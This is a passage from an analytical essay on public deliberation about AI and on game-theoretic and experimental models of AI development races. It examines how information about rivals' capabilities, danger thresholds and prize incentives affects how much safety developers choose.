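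### Who chooses the questions and the briefing?

Meta and Stanford polled ten national samples before and after deliberation in three forums between 2023 and 2025. In every sample, more people said after deliberating that AI had a positive effect on their lives. The share rose by 11.8 percentage points in Turkey and 1.1 in South Africa. Among Americans, it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Americans were therefore less positive after deliberating in 2025 than before deliberating in 2023. The two samples were different people, but two years of news and experience with AI may have changed opinion more than a forum did.

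Different reading material moved people in a different direction. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans spend about three minutes reading one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. The study probably exaggerates the effect, because it had no control group and relied on people to report how much their own views had changed. Twenty of the participants were also Wilson's friends and family. The results don't contradict Meta's, since a person can think that AI is useful today and might cause a catastrophe later. But they suggest that whoever picks the reading can strongly influence whether an "informed" public becomes more hopeful or more afraid.

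The Stanford lab tries to limit this influence by asking outsiders to check its materials. For the forum on agents, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Outside checks can make a briefing fairer, but they help less if participants are given the wrong questions. Participants in the 2024 forum considered how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". They could ask for limits on those experiences, but the question assumed that companies would provide them. All these forums dealt mainly with products and how people should use them. None covered how fast companies should build more capable systems or what rivals should agree with each other, so the forums provide very little evidence of what an informed public would decide on the largest questions.

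### Has anyone acted on the results?

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, according to The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*. In one of these projects, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for an AI model in 2023. This led to a small but definite change when Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The participants voted online without an expert briefing, so the project was closer to a poll than to a deliberation.

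Decisions that came out of the Stanford forums are harder to find. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation an important step but doesn't name a product that the company changed because of it. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, which was also involved, said the results underlined the importance of the areas that Cohere was already focusing on. Companies can also choose which findings to emphasise. Stanford's summary of the 2024 forum stresses consent, transparency and users' discomfort with agents that act without telling them. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* mentions guardrails too, but starts from the conclusion that the public supports "a vision for personalized AI".

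Politicians have also heard about this work. In December 2025, two members of Congress joined researchers and staff from Meta and Cohere at a symposium on public attitudes to AI. The Hoover Institution, which helped organise it, describes a wide-ranging discussion but mentions no one committing to act on what the public had said.

Participants can ask for safeguards without having to provide them, whereas a company that provides them may lose time or customers. A company could fairly object that this makes participants too willing to vote for strict rules, but the public also bears most of the harm if a model goes wrong, as in the release example. An informed citizens' panel would want that developer to hold a flawed model back, even when fear of a rival led the developer to release it. The panel's decision would matter only if someone had the power and the will to enforce it. In Ireland,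 for example, parliament set up a citizens' assembly that recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. The government put the change to a referendum in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters approved it.

The debate over a Colorado AI law allows a comparison between members of the public and groups with a direct interest in the law. The law, passed in 2024, was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating against people in areas such as jobs and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the law's proposals, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. By then, the interested groups had been arguing about the law for more than a year. An official task force had included technology companies and public-interest groups, who knew the subject well. Byte Back's *Colorado AI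 Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* says that they formed two opposing coalitions and found little to agree on.

The governor then called together advocates for business, education and consumers. In March 2026, after five months, they agreed on a replacement for the disputed law, as TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports. The law was due to take effect at the end of June, so the businesses that disliked it had a strong reason to settle. Consumer advocates also had a reason, because legislators had already delayed the law once and might have done so again.

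## Does knowing what rivals can do make an AI race safer?

The two sides in Colorado could bargain because a governor brought them together. Companies and states that develop advanced AI mostly decide separately, and each one's caution depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which knowing more about rivals usually makes a disaster more likely. Better information could still help a laboratory that wrongly believes it is about to be overtaken, which may otherwise cut its safety testing for nothing, much as American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which never built one.

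### A race that the highest score always wins

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

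A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. When µ is large, most capability gaps between teams are too wide for the weaker team to close by dropping its precautions.

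Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three cases that differ in what the teams know. For example, two bitter rivals might have e = 1 and µ = 2.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both are completely safe, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. So neither team lowers its safety level, and the chance of disaster is zero.

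Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level, s, at x/2. If the rival follows this rule, a team's chance of winning is x − s, so its expected payoff is s × (x − s), which is largest when s is half of x. A strong team can take precautions and still probably win, but a weak team has little hope unless it takes risks. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

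If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival has 1.3. If the leader took full precautions, the rival could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.8, and it would, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore lowers its own safety level to 0.2, the size of the gap, where the rival would have to give up every precaution to catch up. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.75, and the chance would have been 25%.

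A leader ahead by 1 or more can take full precautions, but only a quarter of pairs are that far apart. Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

The table gives the general formulas, the results for this example, and the results for two milder rivals in a race where capability matters less. (Where a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions.)

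| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster if e = 1, µ = 2 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No capabilities** | µ / (en) | 0 | 0 |
| **Own capability, x** | x / (en − e + 1) | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| **All capabilities, with a lead of Δ** | Δ / e | 5/12 | 5/12 |

In the last column, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability. With µ = 1, even the strongest possible team leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it does know, it takes full precautions whenever it leads by 0.5 or more. The rival still gets half the value of the prize when the leader succeeds, so it would rather let the leader win safely than take the risks needed to overtake it.

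The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five bitter rivals and µ still at 2, the formulas give a 60% chance of disaster if the teams know nothing and about 67% in the other two cases. A newer model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a related result, in which dividing the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

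### When luck can decide the winner

In reality, a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this in a race between two states. They keep the rest of the earlier model, but a state that leads by d in score now wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

They call m the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time when m is 5 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the earlier model.

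Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If the states discover that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from cutting corners and the stronger one has little to fear. If they discover that they are close, both may cut safety drastically to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm from revealing a close race outweighs the benefit of revealing a wide gap only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck matters more, dropping a precaution adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals keep most of their precautions. Secrecy remains dangerous even at higher levels of luck, because a state that knows only that it is weak will still take risks to catch up.

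"High" decisiveness is less extreme than it sounds. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, open information is riskier than private information once decisiveness (m) passes about 6. At that point, a state with a lead of 0.2 still loses almost a quarter of the time, though one with a lead of 0.48, the average gap in capability between two states, wins 95% of the time. The extra risk from openness may also be small. With the same µ and enmity, the formulas for a race in which the higher score always wins put the chance of disaster just under 50%, whether or not the states can see each other's capabilities.

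Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which a state that is behind could also cause a disaster, for example by running a dangerous test before the leader finishes. This race is riskier than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

### Missiles, satellites and a laboratory game

In 1957, during the Cold War, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States couldn't check, and its air force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Americans had built 40 and had learned that the Soviets had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had shared its true capabilities in a way that others could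 believe.

That is plausible for the first 40 missiles. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning it was far ahead. The model predicts instead that a leader in this position will relax.

The Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but the United States now hurried and launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and did not set off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the idea that close rivals are calmer when they can't see each other. They show whether governments sped up but give little evidence about how much extra risk of an accident anyone accepted.

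An experiment gives a different reason to doubt that openness calms the side that is behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player who chose "Safe" moved forward one step. A player who chose "Unsafe" moved one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but faced a greater risk of a setback if they went on to win or tie. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

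The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, and they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% versions. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. When they then looked for other patterns, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses.

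If laboratories behave like these players, telling one that it is behind may make it more reckless. The game is a weak test of this, because few players fell so far behind that catching up was hopeless, and none played without knowing how their opponent was doing. The risk also fell only on the player who took it.

### Is the prize all or nothing?

The online essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* criticizes models like the 2013 one for having a "cliff", where a team just ahead of its rival is certain to build the AI and a team just behind has no chance. Near the cliff, a tiny cut in safety can greatly improve a team's chance of winning, so the cut is always worth making. If a tiny cut improves that chance only slightly, the team has to weigh the improvement against the loss of safety.

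Suppose a laboratory has an even chance of winning an AI race, and its AI would be safe with probability 0.8. Moving some staff off safety work would raise its chance of winning to 0.55 and lower the probability of safety to 0.76. The laboratory values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 0.8, and an unsafe AI at 0. If the rival's AI would also be safe with probability 0.8, the laboratory's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72 if it leaves the staff in place and about 0.71 if it moves them, so it leaves them. If the rival's AI would be safe with probability only 0.2, moving the staff raises the laboratory's expected payoff from 0.48 to 0.49, so it moves them.

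Knowing about a rival's precautions can therefore matter as much as knowing about its capability. Two companies' policies take rivals' precautions into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes "competitor-contingent commitments", which are meant to apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed. Under either policy, a company that mistakenly believes a rival is careless could take fewer precautions, and good evidence could correct that belief.

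One commenter on the essay thought that such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. Another replied that the harmful incentive is more gradual. Each slightly stronger model brings a developer money and power that help it build the next one, so it is tempted hundreds of times to cut corners. Without a cliff, information about rivals is less dangerous, but developers still face this temptation.

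### Which assumptions fit AI in 2026?

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to knowing nothing about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. That no longer describes the leading companies, which test their own models constantly. Outsiders can test any model a company has released, but they can't see the stronger ones it keeps for internal use. The real situation is therefore between the private and public cases.

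*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the quality gap between the best American and Chinese AI models has narrowed to a few percentage points. Both theoretical models predict that close rivals will react badly to learning each other's positions if the race is decisive.

It is harder to judge whether the AI race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain developers are that more effort will bring success, since that certainty tends to grow as a technology matures. In 2023 they warned against hype about AI, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. By their reasoning, this progress makes the race more decisive and weakens the case for openness about capabilities.

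The present market, however, doesn't look like a contest with one winner. Several companies sell advanced models at the same time, and customers can switch when a better one appears. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading laboratories regularly published capability results and still invested a lot in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict.

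If AI systems took over most AI research, a developer might expect a lead of a few months to become permanent, and it would act on that expectation even if it was wrong. Openness about capabilities is therefore probably helpful while developers expect to share the market, and most dangerous when they believe that whoever is ahead next year will stay ahead.

### Agreements, repeated moves and news of danger

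In both models, each side chooses its safety level once and can't make a deal with the other. This leaves out bargaining, one of the main uses of information about rivals. In the earlier example, where the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, the leader expects 0.2 without a deal and its rival expects nothing. If both took full precautions, the leader would win safely and gain 1. It could promise the rival 0.4 of this, and both would be better off.

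The leader and its rival can't work out who should pay whom unless they know who is ahead. But the rival could break the deal by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8 and winning, which would be worth almost 0.8, or twice what the leader had promised. So the leader also needs to see how careful the rival is being.

Repeated moves let each side respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit. If the news travels slowly enough, they may race forever, since a firm that stops can't rely on its rival finding out in time to stop too. (In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists find that hidden capabilities also make restraint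 harder to sustain.)

Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When each firm has only moderate trust that the other is rational, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

In the models, everyone also knows how much danger remains at each level of precaution. In practice developers are still learning this, and news about danger can reveal how far a developer has got. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding (2026) explains in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that defenders learned from the announcement that they needed to act, while competitors learned that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws. Public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has described starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of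 hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so news of progress can prompt a rival to act quickly.

In Ding's model, a warning proves only that a danger is real. A rival may still speed up after hearing it, because advanced laboratories find dangers more often than others do, so a warning suggests that its sender is advanced. Suppose that 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and that the rival will speed up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a faster rival, so they keep quiet more often, until they send only half of the warnings. The rival then has no clear preference between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after some warnings but not others.

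If laboratories are paid to give warnings, they give more of them, but the rival also speeds up after a larger share. For example, suppose a warning is worth 1.1 to its sender, and a faster rival sets an advanced laboratory back by 2 and any other laboratory by 1. The rival speeds up after 40% of warnings. If a subsidy doubles the value of a warning to 2.2, laboratories give twice as many, and the rival speeds up after 80% of them.

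Ding proves that voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely overall if the sender's only reason for giving them is that it would suffer from the accident too. Such a sender gives a warning only when the protection outweighs the extra risk from a faster rival. This guarantee can fail if the sender gains something else, such as a subsidy or good publicity. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of its April warning "fear-based marketing". He had a competitor's reasons for saying so, but if he was right, Anthropic's decision to give the warning doesn't prove that the warning reduced the risk.

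## Does knowing how large the danger is make people hold back?

Fudenberg and Koh's model, published in September 2026, assumes that every developer already knows how large the danger is, so no developer has to decide whether to warn the others. That month, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace.

In the model, two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability people know how to handle, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves, but both earn more if their AIs improve equally.

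The firms can race, which means always going at full speed, or pace, which means keeping level with the safety threshold. When firms pace, the one ahead waits for the other to catch up.

For example, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 40%, a year of its rival's lowers it by 30%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace. If the yearly risk is the same however far past the threshold they go, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

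| Yearly risk of disaster past the threshold | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Race |
| **5% to 20%** | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| **Above 20%** | Pace |

Below 5%, the extra growth from racing is worth more to both firms than the safety they give up. They would race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace.

When the danger is 10%, both firms would be better off if both slowed to the safe pace. But if a firm that is slightly ahead slows down for a year while its rival races, it permanently gives up almost a fifth of its profit to avoid a roughly one-in-ten chance of losing everything. It therefore keeps racing unless it expects the other firm to slow down too. When the danger is above 20%, the leading firm slows down even if it is sure that its rival won't.

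The effect of accurate information depends on what the firms believed before. If they are racing because they think the yearly risk is 2%, learning that it is 25% gives them reason to slow down without a treaty. If they learn that it is 10%, they may go on racing because they don't trust each other. And if they have been holding back because they feared a risk of 10%, learning that it is really 4% will make them race. Racing will then be the right choice for their own profits, but a yearly risk of 4% adds up to about a 55% chance of disaster over twenty years.

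The firms accept this risk because they count only the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to others. Faster safety research would help too. If the threshold rose at four-fifths of full speed, the cut-offs would fall from 5% and 20% to 2% and 8%, so a yearly risk of 10% would rule out a race.

### When knowledge of the danger isn't enough

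Firms can also learn about the danger too late. In the model, systems that are already past the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. With a yearly risk of 10% and future profits discounted at 15% a year, two evenly matched firms will pause if safety research can catch up within about three years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. A firm that secretly speeds up, for example by using a new model internally for months before releasing it, can build a lead before its rival responds and keep it even if the rival then races. With the same numbers, the firms can sustain pacing with a response delay of more than three years if the yearly risk is 10%, but only about eight months if it is 6%. Below 5%, they won't pace even with complete openness.

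Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. Their calculation assumes that a system creates no danger until its owner releases it. If systems can cause a disaster before release, a long delay is worse than they calculated.

Openness doesn't guarantee restraint either. At a yearly risk of 10%, two firms that can see everything may still race because each expects the other to. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, firms decide when to stop permanently. If they trust each other's rationality too little, they always race until disaster strikes.

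### A threshold that nobody can locate

These firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers don't know how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Climate negotiators have a similar problem, because scientists can't say exactly how much warming would set off abrupt, catastrophic change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation in a game with 400 German students in groups of ten.

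Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. The students first proposed a target for the group and made nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would buy.

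If everyone buys 15 chips, each student spends €6, gets €7.50 back and ends with €32.50. If one student buys none while the others buy 15, the group misses the threshold and that student ends with €22.75. Each student therefore does better by contributing if the others do, which makes this a coordination game.

Other groups didn't know how much they would lose, how many chips they needed, or both, until a computerised wheel settled it after they had bought their chips. Each version had ten groups:

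| What the students didn't know | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing was uncertain** | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **The loss (€10 to €20)** | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **The threshold (100 to 200 chips)** | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both** | 80 | 0 of 10 |

An uncertain threshold destroyed cooperation because it made each chip less valuable to the person buying it. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back, but most chips needed in this range cost €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect, because the expected loss is still €15.

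The students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than those who did, but then bought about half as many chips. Of the students who were uncertain only about the threshold, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. They seem to have understood that the group should be cautious and hoped that others would pay for it.

The size of a danger may still matter, because the uncertain loss in the experiment varied around the same average and nobody played with a much larger one. By the same arithmetic, a loss of more than €95 would have given each student a reason to buy the expensive chips if the others did, even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A developer who expects to die in a catastrophe could therefore have reason to cooperate even with only a vague idea of where the danger starts.

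### How precise does the warning have to be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range of possible thresholds. If the threshold is between 145 and 155 chips, each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by ten percentage points, so it is worth €1.55 to its buyer, including the €0.05 they get back. If the range is 140 to 160, a chip is worth only €0.80, less than the €1 it costs. They therefore predicted that cooperation would collapse if the range exceeded about 16 chips.

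The results were close to this prediction. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups suffered the loss. The share of students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged fell from 80% to 55%. (The results for a known threshold and for the widest range match those from 2012 so exactly that they probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.)

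Scientists could therefore learn a lot about a danger without changing what people do. Every group still suffered the loss when the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 gave them all a chance of avoiding it.

Better evidence often arrives after people have begun to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

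| What the group knew about the threshold | Average final fund | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly $120** | $119 | 90% |
| **$0 to $240 throughout** | $101 | 42% |
| **Narrowed to $84–$156** | $109 | 38% |
| **Narrowed to $108–$132** | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning led people to contribute significantly more in the second half of the game, but the less precise one didn't. It is less clear that the precise warning made groups safer. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. The groups that received the precise warning had also contributed slightly more before it arrived.

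Those groups could have made themselves completely safe by raising $132, or $22 a person. Only two of the ten did so. To save $2 a person, most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and accepted an even chance of losing nearly everything.

Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* summarises the finding by estimating that uncertainty must shrink to within about 10% of the true threshold. That figure probably doesn't apply to other situations. Cooperation failed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment even though their range of 140 to 160 was within 7% of its midpoint. The precision people need depends on how much they stand to lose compared with what it costs them to help.

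The groups that stayed uncertain in the Australian game also did much better than the uncertain German groups, who almost never had any chance of escape. One reason is that the Australian threshold could be as low as $0, so every dollar contributed improved a group's chance of escape. Players could also see after each round whether the others were keeping their word.

AI developers don't know the range of possible thresholds or the odds of each. They could agree on a line themselves, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and promise to pause when a model reaches it. Everyone would then know when to stop. But somebody would have to enforce the agreement, because going slightly past the line wouldn't automatically cause a catastrophe, whereas falling one chip short did for the students.

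### Do people respond more to the risk or to their rival?

In the climate games, the whole group suffered the loss, but in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race game, a setback wiped out only the earnings of the player who had taken the risk. The chance of a setback was the stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The researchers had registered a prediction that people would be more careful when the risk was higher.

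The researchers later added the version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more often than in either of the other versions. But 67 of the 97 players in the 10% version were from South Africa, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% version, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The difference was not significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

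The rules of the game may explain part of the result. If a game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe, the other can win the 100-point prize by choosing Unsafe just once. This brings a 10% chance of a setback if the maximum risk is 90%, and about 7% if it is 60%. The player can expect to earn 99 or 103 points respectively, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. Someone who planned to win by a single unsafe move therefore had little reason to care which version they were in. Most players chose Unsafe more often, though. Someone who chose it 56% of the time and won had about a 50% chance of a setback with the 90% maximum and 34% with the 60% maximum, a difference that should have mattered to them.

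Players' choices were more closely linked to the opponent's last move. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The researchers had not registered predictions about this link or the weaker one with falling behind, so another experiment needs to test both. Some pairs may have contained two bold players who would have taken risks whatever the other did. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the link with the opponent's last move was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

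The experiment is therefore some evidence that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the risk. It can't show what they would do if one player's recklessness could ruin both. A shared risk would give each player more reason to seek an agreement, but less reason to worry about their own unsafe moves, because the other player would bear part of the harm.

### Where does the pressure to race come from?

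If laboratories know about a shared danger and still race, something must outweigh it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm to others and a contest for a commercial prize.

Gan's model follows three laboratories from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

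Gan compares this race with a shared rule that maximises the three laboratories' combined expected earnings. Under that rule, the journey takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The rule leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else, so the laboratories would choose it for purely selfish reasons if they could act together.

The difference comes from how much safety a laboratory demands in return for waiting another month. Gan measures this as a reduction in hazard, the rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. (When the total is small, one point of hazard is roughly one percentage point of probability.) The common rule accepts another month of delay if it removes 0.25 points. A racing laboratory demands about 8.3, which Gan divides as follows:

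| Source of pressure | Points of hazard a month's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| **Impatience** | 0.25 |
| **Harm to others** | 0.50 |
| **Contest for the prize** | 7.50 |

Impatience makes a laboratory value earnings 0.25% less for each month they are delayed. Each laboratory also ignores the harm to others, counting only the third of the danger from its own speed that falls on itself. The total hazard must therefore fall by three times as much, 0.75 points, before waiting a month is worthwhile. The contest adds far more, because a laboratory that arrives a month later than its rivals is less likely to win the prize and so loses about 2.5% of its expected earnings. The hazard must again fall by three times that amount to make up for the loss.

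Harm to others multiplies the effect of the contest, so the share of the risk each one causes depends on which is removed first. Removing only the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Making each laboratory count all the danger it creates, while leaving the contest in place, cuts it to 33%. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, 39% if second, and 65% on average. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and harm to others becomes the larger cause.

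Gan assumed a racing speed and then made the contest strong enough for informed laboratories to choose it. These figures therefore show how strong the contest would have to be for people who knew of a 75% risk to keep going at that speed. They don't prove that real laboratories race mainly for the prize. Real developers might race simply because they think the danger is much smaller, and if so, convincing evidence could slow them down.

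Evidence that the danger has fallen would lead the laboratories to go faster. If safety research became a quarter more productive and they kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 63%. Because they would speed up, it would drop only to 66%.

A laboratory that slows down alone can achieve only part of what a common rule would. In Gan's example, if one of the three laboratories adopts the slow pace, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

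Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about the example one company can set. In their model, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to being more careful. Yet firms in the model may keep racing even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody built the technology, because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another. But in Gan's model, a slight slowdown by one laboratory makes the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps.

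## What if people agree on the facts but want different things?

In Gan's model, impatience explains only a small part of the pressure to race. But people can differ greatly in how long they are willing to wait, even if they agree about the danger and have no competitors.

Suppose everyone agrees that launching a superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that waiting 20 years would remove the risk, and that a successful launch would give everyone then alive another 100 years of life. Launching now gives each person 0.9 × 100 = 90 expected years. Waiting gives only 10 years to someone with 10 years left, who will die before the launch. Someone young enough to live through the wait gets those 20 years and then another 100, or 120 in all.

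The old person should therefore want to launch now, and the young person should want to wait. (Part of the young person's gain from waiting comes from the 100 years starting later, but they would still choose to wait if a delayed launch gave them only 100 years in total.) A better forecast wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on every probability. Even if the risk turned out to be 80%, launching now would be worth 20 years to the old person, twice as much as waiting.

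They might still find a compromise. If the risk falls steadily over the 20 years, a launch after nine years is worth 103.5 years to each of them, and both prefer that to launching now. Good evidence about how fast the risk will fall could help them reach this deal. But the deal appeals to the old person only because they know they will live for exactly 10 years. If the old person instead has a one-in-ten chance of dying each year, the first year of delay takes away about 9 expected years and adds only about 1.5, so they want to launch at once.

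Someone who gives future people the same weight as people alive today will want to wait, whatever their own age. If 100 billion people would otherwise live after the present generation, a 10% chance of extinction means 10 billion fewer future lives on average, more than the number of people alive now. People who care less about the future may not want to wait. Launching now gives the old person 80 more expected years than waiting does, so at a 10% risk of extinction they will wait only if they value humanity's future more than 800 years of their own life. A person who thinks it harms nobody if future people never exist will leave them out of the calculation.

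### How much risk is faster growth worth?

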